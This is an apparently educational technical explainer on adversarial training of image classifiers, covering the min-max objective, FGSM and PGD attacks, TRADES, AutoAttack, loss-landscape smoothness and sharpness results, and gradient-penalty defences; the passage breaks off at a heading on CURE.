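# Smoothing the loss landscape and changing gradient descent in adversarial training

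## What is adversarial training, and what is its loss landscape?

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. An attack algorithm alters each training input to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered input paired with its correct label. The method is more than ten years old, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still call it a leading defence. However, it is harder to optimise than ordinary training, and much of the robustness a network gains on its training data fails to carry over to new data. Researchers have tried to ease both problems by smoothing the loss (the number that training reduces), by changing the learning rate or the strength of the attack during training, and by replacing the usual form of gradient descent. Most of their experiments use image classifiers.

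Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon.

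Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight, even though the change in each pixel is too small to notice. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Theorists are still working out how general the problem is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*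 (2026).

### The min-max objective

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a real gibbon, so every study sets a maximum size for the change δ, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Size is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some studies use the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change.

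Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem with two layers. For a finite training set it reads:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

θ is the network's weights, and f is the function the network computes with them. The i-th of the n training images is xᵢ, its correct label is yᵢ, and δᵢ is the change to that image. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

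The max inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, which searches for the most damaging change within the budget. The min outside is the outer minimisation, which chooses the weights θ that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. This average, as a function of θ, is the adversarial loss. When ε is zero, the formula becomes that of ordinary training.

This formulation is attractive because a small enough inner maximum for an image guarantees that no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so training has to rely on approximations.

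### One training step

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L means the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the input. For a deep network, it is an approximation based on the gradient at a single point.

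Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures repeatedly. It takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, +ε)

Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. The clip performs the projection by moving any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

A typical training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this. The program draws a batch of, say, 128 images and gives each one a random starting change between −8/255 and +8/255 per pixel value. It runs the altered images through the network, computes the loss, and sends the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Every pixel value moves by 2/255 in the direction of its sign. A value that stood at +7/255 and moved up would now be at +9/255, so the clip returns it to +8/255; a second clip keeps the image itself within the legal range of brightness.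 With PGD-10 this happens ten times, which is enough travel (20/255) to cross the whole width of the budget (16/255). Then the program holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way against it:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(f(x + δ), y)

where η is the learning rate. This last line is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the same update that ordinary training uses on unaltered images.

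That update treats δ as fixed, even though the worst δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which says that for suitably well-behaved functions, the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to lower the whole min-max objective. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also checked the inner search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts ended at many different places with very similar loss values, which suggests that one run usually reaches about as high a loss as a gradient-based search can find.

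Adversarial training is slow because an attack of N steps adds N gradient computations to every weight update. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe on their own hardware at 4,966 minutes, more than three days.

### The TRADES loss

Many later methods start from a different loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two groups: images that it gets wrong even without an attack, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change pushes them over. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In the form now common it minimises the average of

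CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities departs from another and is zero when they agree. The label y appears only in the first term. The second term penalises any difference between the predictions for the altered image x′ and the original, whether or not the original prediction is correct, so it directly discourages predictions that change quickly around an image. The attack inside TRADES needs to start from a small random perturbation, because at x′ = x the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

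The number β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack). When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Testing robustness: AutoAttack and gradient masking

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a figure means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% of those attacked with FGSM and 45.8% of those attacked with 20-step PGD. A stronger attack could still lower the figure further.

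Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to make such figures comparable. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and the settings stay the same for every network, so nobody can tune the test in a defence's favour. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage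 points.

Several of those collapses came from gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways this can arise, including randomised defences and operations whose gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding can also cause it. If a network's outputs are very large, the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. In Croce and Hein's tests, the cross-entropy version of their attack left one CIFAR-10 defence with 89.5% accuracy, while the version with the scale-free loss reduced it to zero.

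### Two loss landscapes

The phrase "loss landscape" has two meanings in this field, and papers do not always say which they intend.

The input loss landscape shows how the loss changes as one input moves while the weights stay fixed. An attacker moves the input across this landscape to increase the loss. If the loss stays low for every perturbation of an image within the attack budget, the network is robust at that image. Gradient masking often appears as a rough surface. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots an extremely spiky one, full of local minima that would trap a simple gradient attack. Much of the roughness disappears once the evaluators switch off the defence's randomness.

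The weight loss landscape describes how the adversarial loss, which training minimizes, changes with the network's weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) plots it by shifting all of a trained network's weights by varying amounts along a random direction and measuring the adversarial loss after each shift. Each measurement needs new adversarial examples, because those made for the original weights are weaker against the shifted ones. Earlier studies that reused the original examples underestimated the loss.

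Adversarial training acts directly on the input loss landscape, since it penalises any rise in loss within the perturbation budget. Its effect on the weight loss landscape is much less obvious. Flatness in one does not imply flatness in the other. For example, a network that ignores its input has a perfectly flat input landscape, however sharply its loss changes with its weights.

### Smoothness and sharpness

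A derivative gives the slope of a curve at a point. A network with millions of weights has one slope for each of them, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent trusts the gradient for the length of one step, which works only if the slopes stay roughly right over that distance. Smoothness makes this requirement exact. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes at a bounded rate, meaning that there is some fixed number K for which

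‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

whichever two settings of the weights one compares. The curve w² passes, because its slope, 2w, changes steadily. The curve |w| fails, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The adversarial loss has kinks like that one, since a tiny shift in the weights can move the worst input somewhere else.

Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights, and a minimum with low curvature is called flat. For example, the one-weight loss (k/2)·w² has its minimum at zero. Its slope is k·w, and its curvature, the derivative of the slope, is k. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if k is 1, and by 0.5 if k is 100. With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction in which they move. The Hessian is a table of all the second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most strongly curved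 direction. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the top eigenvalues to estimate K near the current weights.

Curvature also affects the optimiser. One step of gradient descent on the same curve turns w into (1 − ηk)·w. With η = 0.03 and k = 1, each step moves the weight 3% closer to the minimum. With k = 100, w becomes −2w, so each step doubles the distance from the minimum. A loss can be both smooth and sharp, since this second curve is smooth in the formal sense despite its high curvature.

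### Two kinds of overfitting

Robust overfitting happens when robust accuracy falls on the test data while still rising on the training data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented it on four image datasets. In the paper's CIFAR-10 run, test accuracy against PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

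The result is a wide robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy in training and in testing. The adversarial weight perturbation paper reports this gap for a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), the model reached 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. This gap is 41 points, compared with less than 10 for ordinary training on clean images.

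Catastrophic overfitting is a separate failure in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch. It is most common when training uses a single-step attack such as FGSM. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, while PGD-10 training reached 50.48%. Accuracy against FGSM itself rises sharply at the same moment, so it does not reveal the failure. Teymourian and colleagues note that it can even exceed clean accuracy.

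*Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) condenses the method's many variants into one general algorithm. Its inputs include a loss function, a learning-rate schedule and an optimisation algorithm, and the remedies modify these. Some change the loss, either by penalising roughness around each training example or, as in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), by computing the loss at weights shifted to increase it. Others change the schedule, varying the learning rate or ε during training. The rest change the update rule, the formula that turns gradients into new weights, or average the weights it produces.

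## Why is the adversarial loss harder to minimise than the ordinary loss?

In ordinary training, the loss on an image changes only when the weights change. In adversarial training, the image changes too, because the attack searches for the worst input again at every step. The new worst input is often close to the old one, and the gradient changes little. But sometimes it is far away, and the gradient jumps. These jumps weaken the guarantees that gradient descent has on smooth functions. In experiments with image classifiers, training with a large perturbation budget also starts more slowly and does not fully converge.

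### The gradient at the worst input

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image, given the weights θ and a change δ to the image, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g within the budget. Danskin's theorem, which justifies holding the attack fixed during a weight update, gives the gradient of φ when there is exactly one worst change, δ*. If g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ, and the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, then

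∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

A tiny change in the weights may move the worst-case perturbation δ*, but near a maximum that movement hardly affects the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights remains.

If several changes tie for worst, φ may have a kink, and the theorem gives only its slope in each direction h:

φ′(θ, h) = max over the tied changes δ of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ)

Mądry and colleagues concluded from this that a small enough step against the gradient at any one of the worst changes lowers the adversarial loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the loss, whatever the learning rate.

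This can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose that two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, and that the loss has gradient (2, 1) at the first and (−1, 1) at the second. A small step against the first gradient, in the direction (−2, −1), lowers the loss at the first change but raises it at the second. The adversarial loss is the larger of the two, so it goes up. A small step against the second gradient also raises the adversarial loss. Yet lowering the second weight alone would reduce both losses. The original proof showed that φ rises along the gradient, but at a kink this does not imply that φ falls in the opposite direction.

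Exact ties are presumably rare in practice, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns in its appendix that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a useless direction for updating the weights, or even a zero one. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed this by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so a step against its gradient still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Latorre and colleagues built an update that avoids the flaw they had found, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But they report that standard PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are common in image classifiers, and that current theory can't explain why.

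### A kink in a one-parameter model

Liu and colleagues illustrate the kink with a model that has a single weight θ. The input is x = 1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), which is small when θx is very negative. Ordinary training therefore pushes θ down without limit.

An attacker with budget ε can place the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If θ is positive, a larger input raises the loss, so the worst input is 1 + ε. If θ is negative, the worst input is 1 − ε. As θ passes through zero, the worst input leaps from one end of the range to the other. The adversarial loss is then

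log(1 + exp((1 + ε)θ)) for θ > 0

log(1 + exp((1 − ε)θ)) for θ < 0

The slope of log(1 + exp(aθ)) at zero is a/2, which gives (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right.

| Budget ε | Slope just left of θ = 0 | Slope just right of θ = 0 | Adversarial loss at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.80 |

At θ = 0 the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every attack budget ε. With ε = 0.6, moving θ below zero still lowers the loss, though the slope is less than half as steep as in ordinary training. With ε = 1.2, it no longer lowers the loss, because the attacker can push the input past zero to −0.2. The minimum is then at θ = 0, where the model is a constant classifier that predicts a probability of one half for every input.

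Gradient descent has trouble even finding this minimum. At θ = 0.01 the slope is about 1.1, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to about −0.10. The slope there is only about −0.1, so θ moves back by about 0.01 a step. After about ten steps it crosses zero, and the next step sends it back to the negative side. However long training lasts, the gradient never shrinks towards zero, as it would near the minimum of a smooth curve.

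Models with more than one weight can also collapse to a constant classifier. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss once the budget is large enough. Their proof doesn't extend to deep networks, because the loss of a deep network isn't convex. But deep networks usually start with weights close to zero, so they could get stuck in a similar way early in training.

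### How large the jumps can be

For general models, Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights, with constant K, and that its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most Kₓ per unit of movement in the input. Their Proposition 2 then bounds the change in the gradient of the adversarial loss:

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε · Kₓ

(The paper writes the extra term as 2εL with a subscript, where L is the constant called Kₓ here and not the loss.)

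The proof bounds the difference between the two gradients in two steps. First, it changes the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the worst input for θ₁, which changes the gradient by at most K · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Then it keeps the weights at θ₂ and switches to the worst input for θ₂. Both inputs lie within ε of the same image, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the switch changes the gradient by at most 2εKₓ.

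Only the first term vanishes as the two settings of the weights come together. So although the loss is continuous, the bound allows its gradient to jump between almost identical settings, and the largest possible jump is proportional to the budget. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. The one-parameter model reaches the limit exactly. At θ = 0 its gradient changes by half of any change in the input, so 2εKₓ equals ε, which is the gap between the two slopes in the table.

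ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, put kinks in even the ordinary loss. The bound for networks with these units has further constants in addition to the 2εKₓ term.

The extra term also weakens the convergence guarantee for SGD. On a smooth loss, with unbiased gradients of bounded variance and a suitably small learning rate, the gradient norm tends to zero over a long run. With the extra term, Liu and colleagues can only bound how often the gradient is large. The share of steps on which the gradient norm exceeds γ · εKₓ is below 4/(γ − 2)², for γ above 2. (The paper prints the denominator as γ² − 2γ + 4, but its last inequality gives (γ − 2)².) For γ = 10, the bound is about 6% of steps. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that gradients stay large in any particular run.

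### Does the attack have to jump?

Proposition 2 doesn't prove that the adversarial loss is non-smooth either. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that it allows the two worst inputs to be up to 2ε apart even when the weights barely differ. If the worst input instead moves at most C times as far as the weights do, the extra term shrinks with the change in the weights, and the adversarial loss is smooth with constant K + C · Kₓ. In their analysis, how the worst input moves depends on the norm that defines the budget.

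For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst change to the input has an exact formula. Under an ℓ2 budget, it has length ε and points along the weight vector or against it, depending on the label. It turns only slightly when the weights turn slightly, so the adversarial loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero, although its smoothness constant is larger than in ordinary training. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change depends on the weights only through their signs, so it sits at a corner of a cube and stays there until a sign changes. When one weight crosses zero, the worst change jumps along an edge of the cube, a distance of 2ε. The loss can have a kink wherever a weight changes sign, so a model with many weights has many possible kinks.

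Deep networks have no such formula. Kanai and colleagues show that if the worst input lies strictly inside the budget, at a proper peak of the loss, it moves smoothly as the weights change, provided the change is small enough. The same holds on the boundary of an ℓ2 budget. Their argument fails on the boundary of an ℓ∞ budget because the ℓ∞ norm has corners. They acknowledge that a network's loss may have several peaks around one image. If the attack finds one peak before a weight update and another after it, the gradient can jump under either norm.

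Flattening the loss around each input can weaken the smoothness guarantee from this analysis. The smoothness constant is K + Kₓ²/c, where c measures how strongly the loss curves at its peak. (On the boundary, c also reflects the curvature of the constraint.) A flatter peak means a smaller c and a larger constant, because a small change in the weights can then move the highest-loss input a long way. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial training is hard even where the loss is smooth. They propose Entropy-SGD, which smooths the loss over nearby weights instead. However, the formula is an upper bound, and flattening the loss may also reduce Kₓ, so the actual gradient need not become less stable.

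### What happens in real networks

Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and budgets from 0 to 8/255. They examined the first and last 2,000 weight updates.

In the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with a larger budget had smaller gradients, their weights moved away from the starting point more slowly, and their error on attacked training images fell more slowly. In the last 2,000, the network trained on clean images had a gradient close to zero, while the others still had sizeable gradients that grew with the budget. Small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, behaved the same way.

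Adversarial training sometimes fails from the start. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every image. Adversarial training tends to favour such units, since no change to the input affects their output. If a whole layer dies, no gradient can pass back through it, and the network gives the same answer to every image. This happens mostly in narrow networks under large budgets. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, the two narrowest networks in one comparison failed to train under a fixed budget, but reached competitive accuracy when the budget grew gradually from zero. Periodic adversarial scheduling is based on the same idea. Good weights therefore existed for these networks, but the optimiser failed to reach them under the fixed budget.

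Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by estimating the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of each trained network. On both datasets the eigenvalues rose with the attack budget ε, so training under stronger attacks ended at sharper minima. Liu and colleagues also prove a matching result for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. If the size of the weight vector is fixed and the classifier still gets every example right under attack, curvature increases with ε in every direction. This happens because an attack pushes examples towards the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most.

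Cross-entropy loses both its slope and its curvature as a network becomes confident in the right labels. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training makes a network much more confident in those labels than adversarial training does, so the late-training differences in gradients and eigenvalues may partly reflect how well each network fits its training data. Liu and colleagues adjusted the eigenvalues for the overall scale of the loss, but they measured that scale at random weights, where the CIFAR-10 loss was about 2.30 for every budget. The adjustment therefore can't correct for different losses at the end of training.

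In another test, they shifted a trained network's weights slightly both ways along a chosen direction, ran the PGD attack on each version, and compared the resulting changes to the images. When the direction was random, the two sets of changes were very similar and robust error stayed the same. When it was the direction of greatest curvature, the changes were much less alike and robust error rose steeply. So the worst inputs move most when the weights shift in the directions where the loss curves most, as the theory predicts.

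They also looked for curved paths through weight space that connect pairs of independently trained networks while keeping the loss low. Such paths are easy to find after ordinary training or adversarial training with a small budget. With larger budgets, even the best path they found passed through weights with a noticeably higher loss.

### The edge of stability

Whether a loss is too sharp for gradient descent depends on the learning rate η. On the one-weight loss (k/2)·w², gradient descent converges to the minimum only if the curvature k is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01.

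*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) studies ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. It finds that sharpness climbs steadily until it reaches this limit, 2/η, and then hovers around it. At that point the loss starts to go up and down from step to step, but it keeps falling over longer stretches. If the experimenter cuts the learning rate, sharpness immediately begins to climb again and stops near the new, higher limit. The learning rate thus limits how sharp the solution can become.

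### Large steps in adversarial logistic regression

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, asked whether adversarial training behaves in the same way. They began with logistic regression, because the formula for the worst change turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. For an example x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the adversarial loss under an ℓ∞ budget is

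log(1 + exp(−y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁))

Here w is the weight vector and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The second term in the exponent is the damage done by the attack, and it has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

If one linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack, many others usually do too, so it matters which one training finds. When the weight vector w has length 1, an example's robust margin, y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₁, is its distance from the decision boundary after the worst attack. The robust max-margin direction is the w that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible. Feng and Paudice prove that full-batch gradient descent converges to this direction at any constant learning rate. An earlier proof required learning rates exponentially small in the square root of the dimension, far smaller than anyone uses.

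Large steps therefore don't change which classifier gradient descent converges to, but convergence is very slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks in proportion to (ln ln t)/(ln t), where t is the number of steps. That ratio is about 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. Feng and Paudice also give a dataset of two examples on which gradient descent converges no faster than this.

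The loss falls faster, roughly as 1/t on any given dataset. However, the constant in front depends on the dataset, and no single rate covers them all. To prove this, Feng and Paudice choose a number of steps T and build a training set with just one example:

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² of the small entries

The vector's length is only √5. Each small entry is smaller than ε, so the attacker can reverse its sign, and the best weight for it is zero. A classifier that uses only the first entry has a robust margin of 2 − ε.

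Gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero, and its first step makes the weight on every small entry slightly positive. The ‖w‖₁ term then pushes each of these weights back past zero, and they keep oscillating around it. Each swing reduces the margin only slightly, but there are q² of them. At large step sizes, the first entry adds at most 4ηT to the margin, while the small entries together subtract at least ηεT²/2, so the loss stays high. At small step sizes, T steps are too few to reduce the loss much. For any step size, the loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on ε.

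If training continues on this example, the loss tends to zero but rises infinitely often along the way. By contrast, Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 proof by Wu and colleagues that the loss in ordinary logistic regression eventually falls at every step, and that a well-chosen large step size reduces it roughly as 1/T².

This is an extreme worst case. For a run of 1,000 steps, the example needs 16 trillion small entries, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but it is weak evidence of how fast training goes on photographs.

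### Do adversarial minima end up sharper or flatter?

Feng and Paudice then trained four kinds of neural network on a small part of CIFAR-10, again with full-batch gradient descent. In ordinary training, sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it in all but one setting, which agrees with the earlier work. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then it swung up and down while drifting lower, and ended well below 2/η. The same pattern appeared with FGSM and PGD, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and on a dataset of house numbers. When they replaced the attack with small random changes to the images, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so the decline comes from the attack and not simply from showing the network different images at each step.

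They offer a partial explanation based on a model with two weights, a and b, which predicts b(a + z) for an input z. The training set is the single input z = 0 with target 0. In ordinary training, the model fits this example perfectly whenever a or b is zero, and gradient descent can stop at a = 0 with a large b, where the sharpness is close to 2/η. If an attacker can move z, this solution has a high loss, because a large b multiplies any change in the input. Adversarial training therefore drives b to zero, and the remaining sharpness is of order η + ε², which is tiny for typical values. In this model, a weight that makes the output sensitive to the input also makes the loss sharp, so training against the attack removes both problems. Whether deep networks work the same way is an open question.

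These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that larger budgets lead to sharper minima, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, four classes |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
| Optimiser | Minibatch SGD with momentum | Full-batch gradient descent |
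| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold twice | Constant |
| ℓ∞ budgets | Up to 8/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 |
| Comparison | Trained networks with different budgets | Sharpness during each run, against 2/η |

The loss function may account for much of the disagreement. In ordinary training with mean squared error, sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that with cross-entropy, sharpness falls again after oscillating for a while. The ordinary baseline run would therefore end fairly flat in Liu and colleagues' experiment and fairly sharp in Feng and Paudice's. An adversarial run of intermediate sharpness would look sharp compared with Liu and colleagues' baseline but flat compared with Feng and Paudice's.

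The learning rate could matter too. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness after cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001. For plain gradient descent, this raises the limit on sharpness, 2/η, from 20 to 2,000, so sharpness can grow further. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites evidence that minibatch SGD instead stays near a limit set by the curvature along the gradients of individual batches, so the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian may not be the right number to compare with 2/η. Neither experiment varies these factors one at a time, so we can't yet tell which matters most.

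According to Feng and Paudice, both studies compute the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Their sharpness figures therefore leave out the jump in the gradient when the worst input switches (Proposition 2). A network could be at a minimum that looks flat by this measure and still have gradients that change abruptly from one step to the next.

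## Can smoothing the loss around each input replace multi-step attacks in training?

Adversarial training is slow because PGD needs several steps to find a high-loss input when the loss is curved. If the loss rose in a straight line across the perturbation budget, one FGSM step would be enough, and the gradient at the clean image would give the loss at the worst input. Several methods therefore shorten or drop the attack and add a penalty that keeps the loss flat or straight around each training image. They recover most of the robustness of PGD training, and one of them, local linearity regularisation, beat PGD training in its original tests. How much time they save depends heavily on how many attack steps the comparison uses.

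### Slope, curvature and the safe distance

Suppose an attack moves an image a distance r in some direction, along which the loss has slope g and curvature κ. The loss then rises by about gr + κr²/2. If a rise of c is enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the safe distance is the r that solves

gr + κr²/2 = c

| Slope g | Curvature κ | Safe distance r, for c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
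| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.14 |

Curvature alone can halve the safe distance. When the curvature is high, even removing the slope does almost nothing to help, because the loss curves upwards as soon as the image changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved a version of this for images with thousands of pixel values. With g as the length of the input gradient and κ as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, no change shorter than r (in the ℓ2 norm) can fool a two-class model if the loss is quadratic near the image. This bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about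 0.02 for two random directions.

The safe distance also depends on the tolerable rise c. Dividing the loss by ten divides g, κ and c by ten, so the safe distance doesn't change. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses a similar argument to explain why one form of defensive distillation, an early defence, fails. That form shrinks the gradients by pushing the predicted probabilities of all classes closer together, but this also shrinks c.

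Training on adversarial examples by itself makes the loss less curved around each input. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 on them, this curvature fell sharply. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy against one-step FGSM and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%, so twenty steps did little more damage than one. The lower curvature might still have been a side effect of whatever made the network robust. One way to test this is to reduce the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples.

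### Penalising the input gradient

The simplest penalty acts on the slope alone. In Finlay and Oberman's form, training minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (λ/2) · ‖∇ₓ L(f(x), y)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The right norm depends on the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an FGSM step raises a linear loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the penalty uses that sum, the ℓ1 norm. For an ℓ2 budget it uses the gradient's ordinary length.

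To apply the penalty, the program runs the clean image through the network and sends the gradient back to the pixels, as FGSM does. It then has to work out how the size of that gradient depends on the weights, which means differentiating through the first backward pass. This technique, double backpropagation, dates from 1991 and becomes expensive in large networks. Finlay and Oberman avoided it by taking a short step h along the gradient's direction d (scaled to length one) and measuring how much the loss rises:

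‖∇ₓ L‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

With this shortcut, training on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. That was about 50% longer than ordinary training.

The evidence for gradient penalties was mixed for years. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made to fool other models. This is a weak test, since an attacker with access to the network can usually do better by attacking it directly. Finlay and Oberman reported results competitive with PGD training, but acknowledged that earlier gradient penalties had not matched it. They also pointed out that a small gradient is not enough if the loss departs quickly from its linear approximation, which is the problem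 in the last row of the table above.

### CURE

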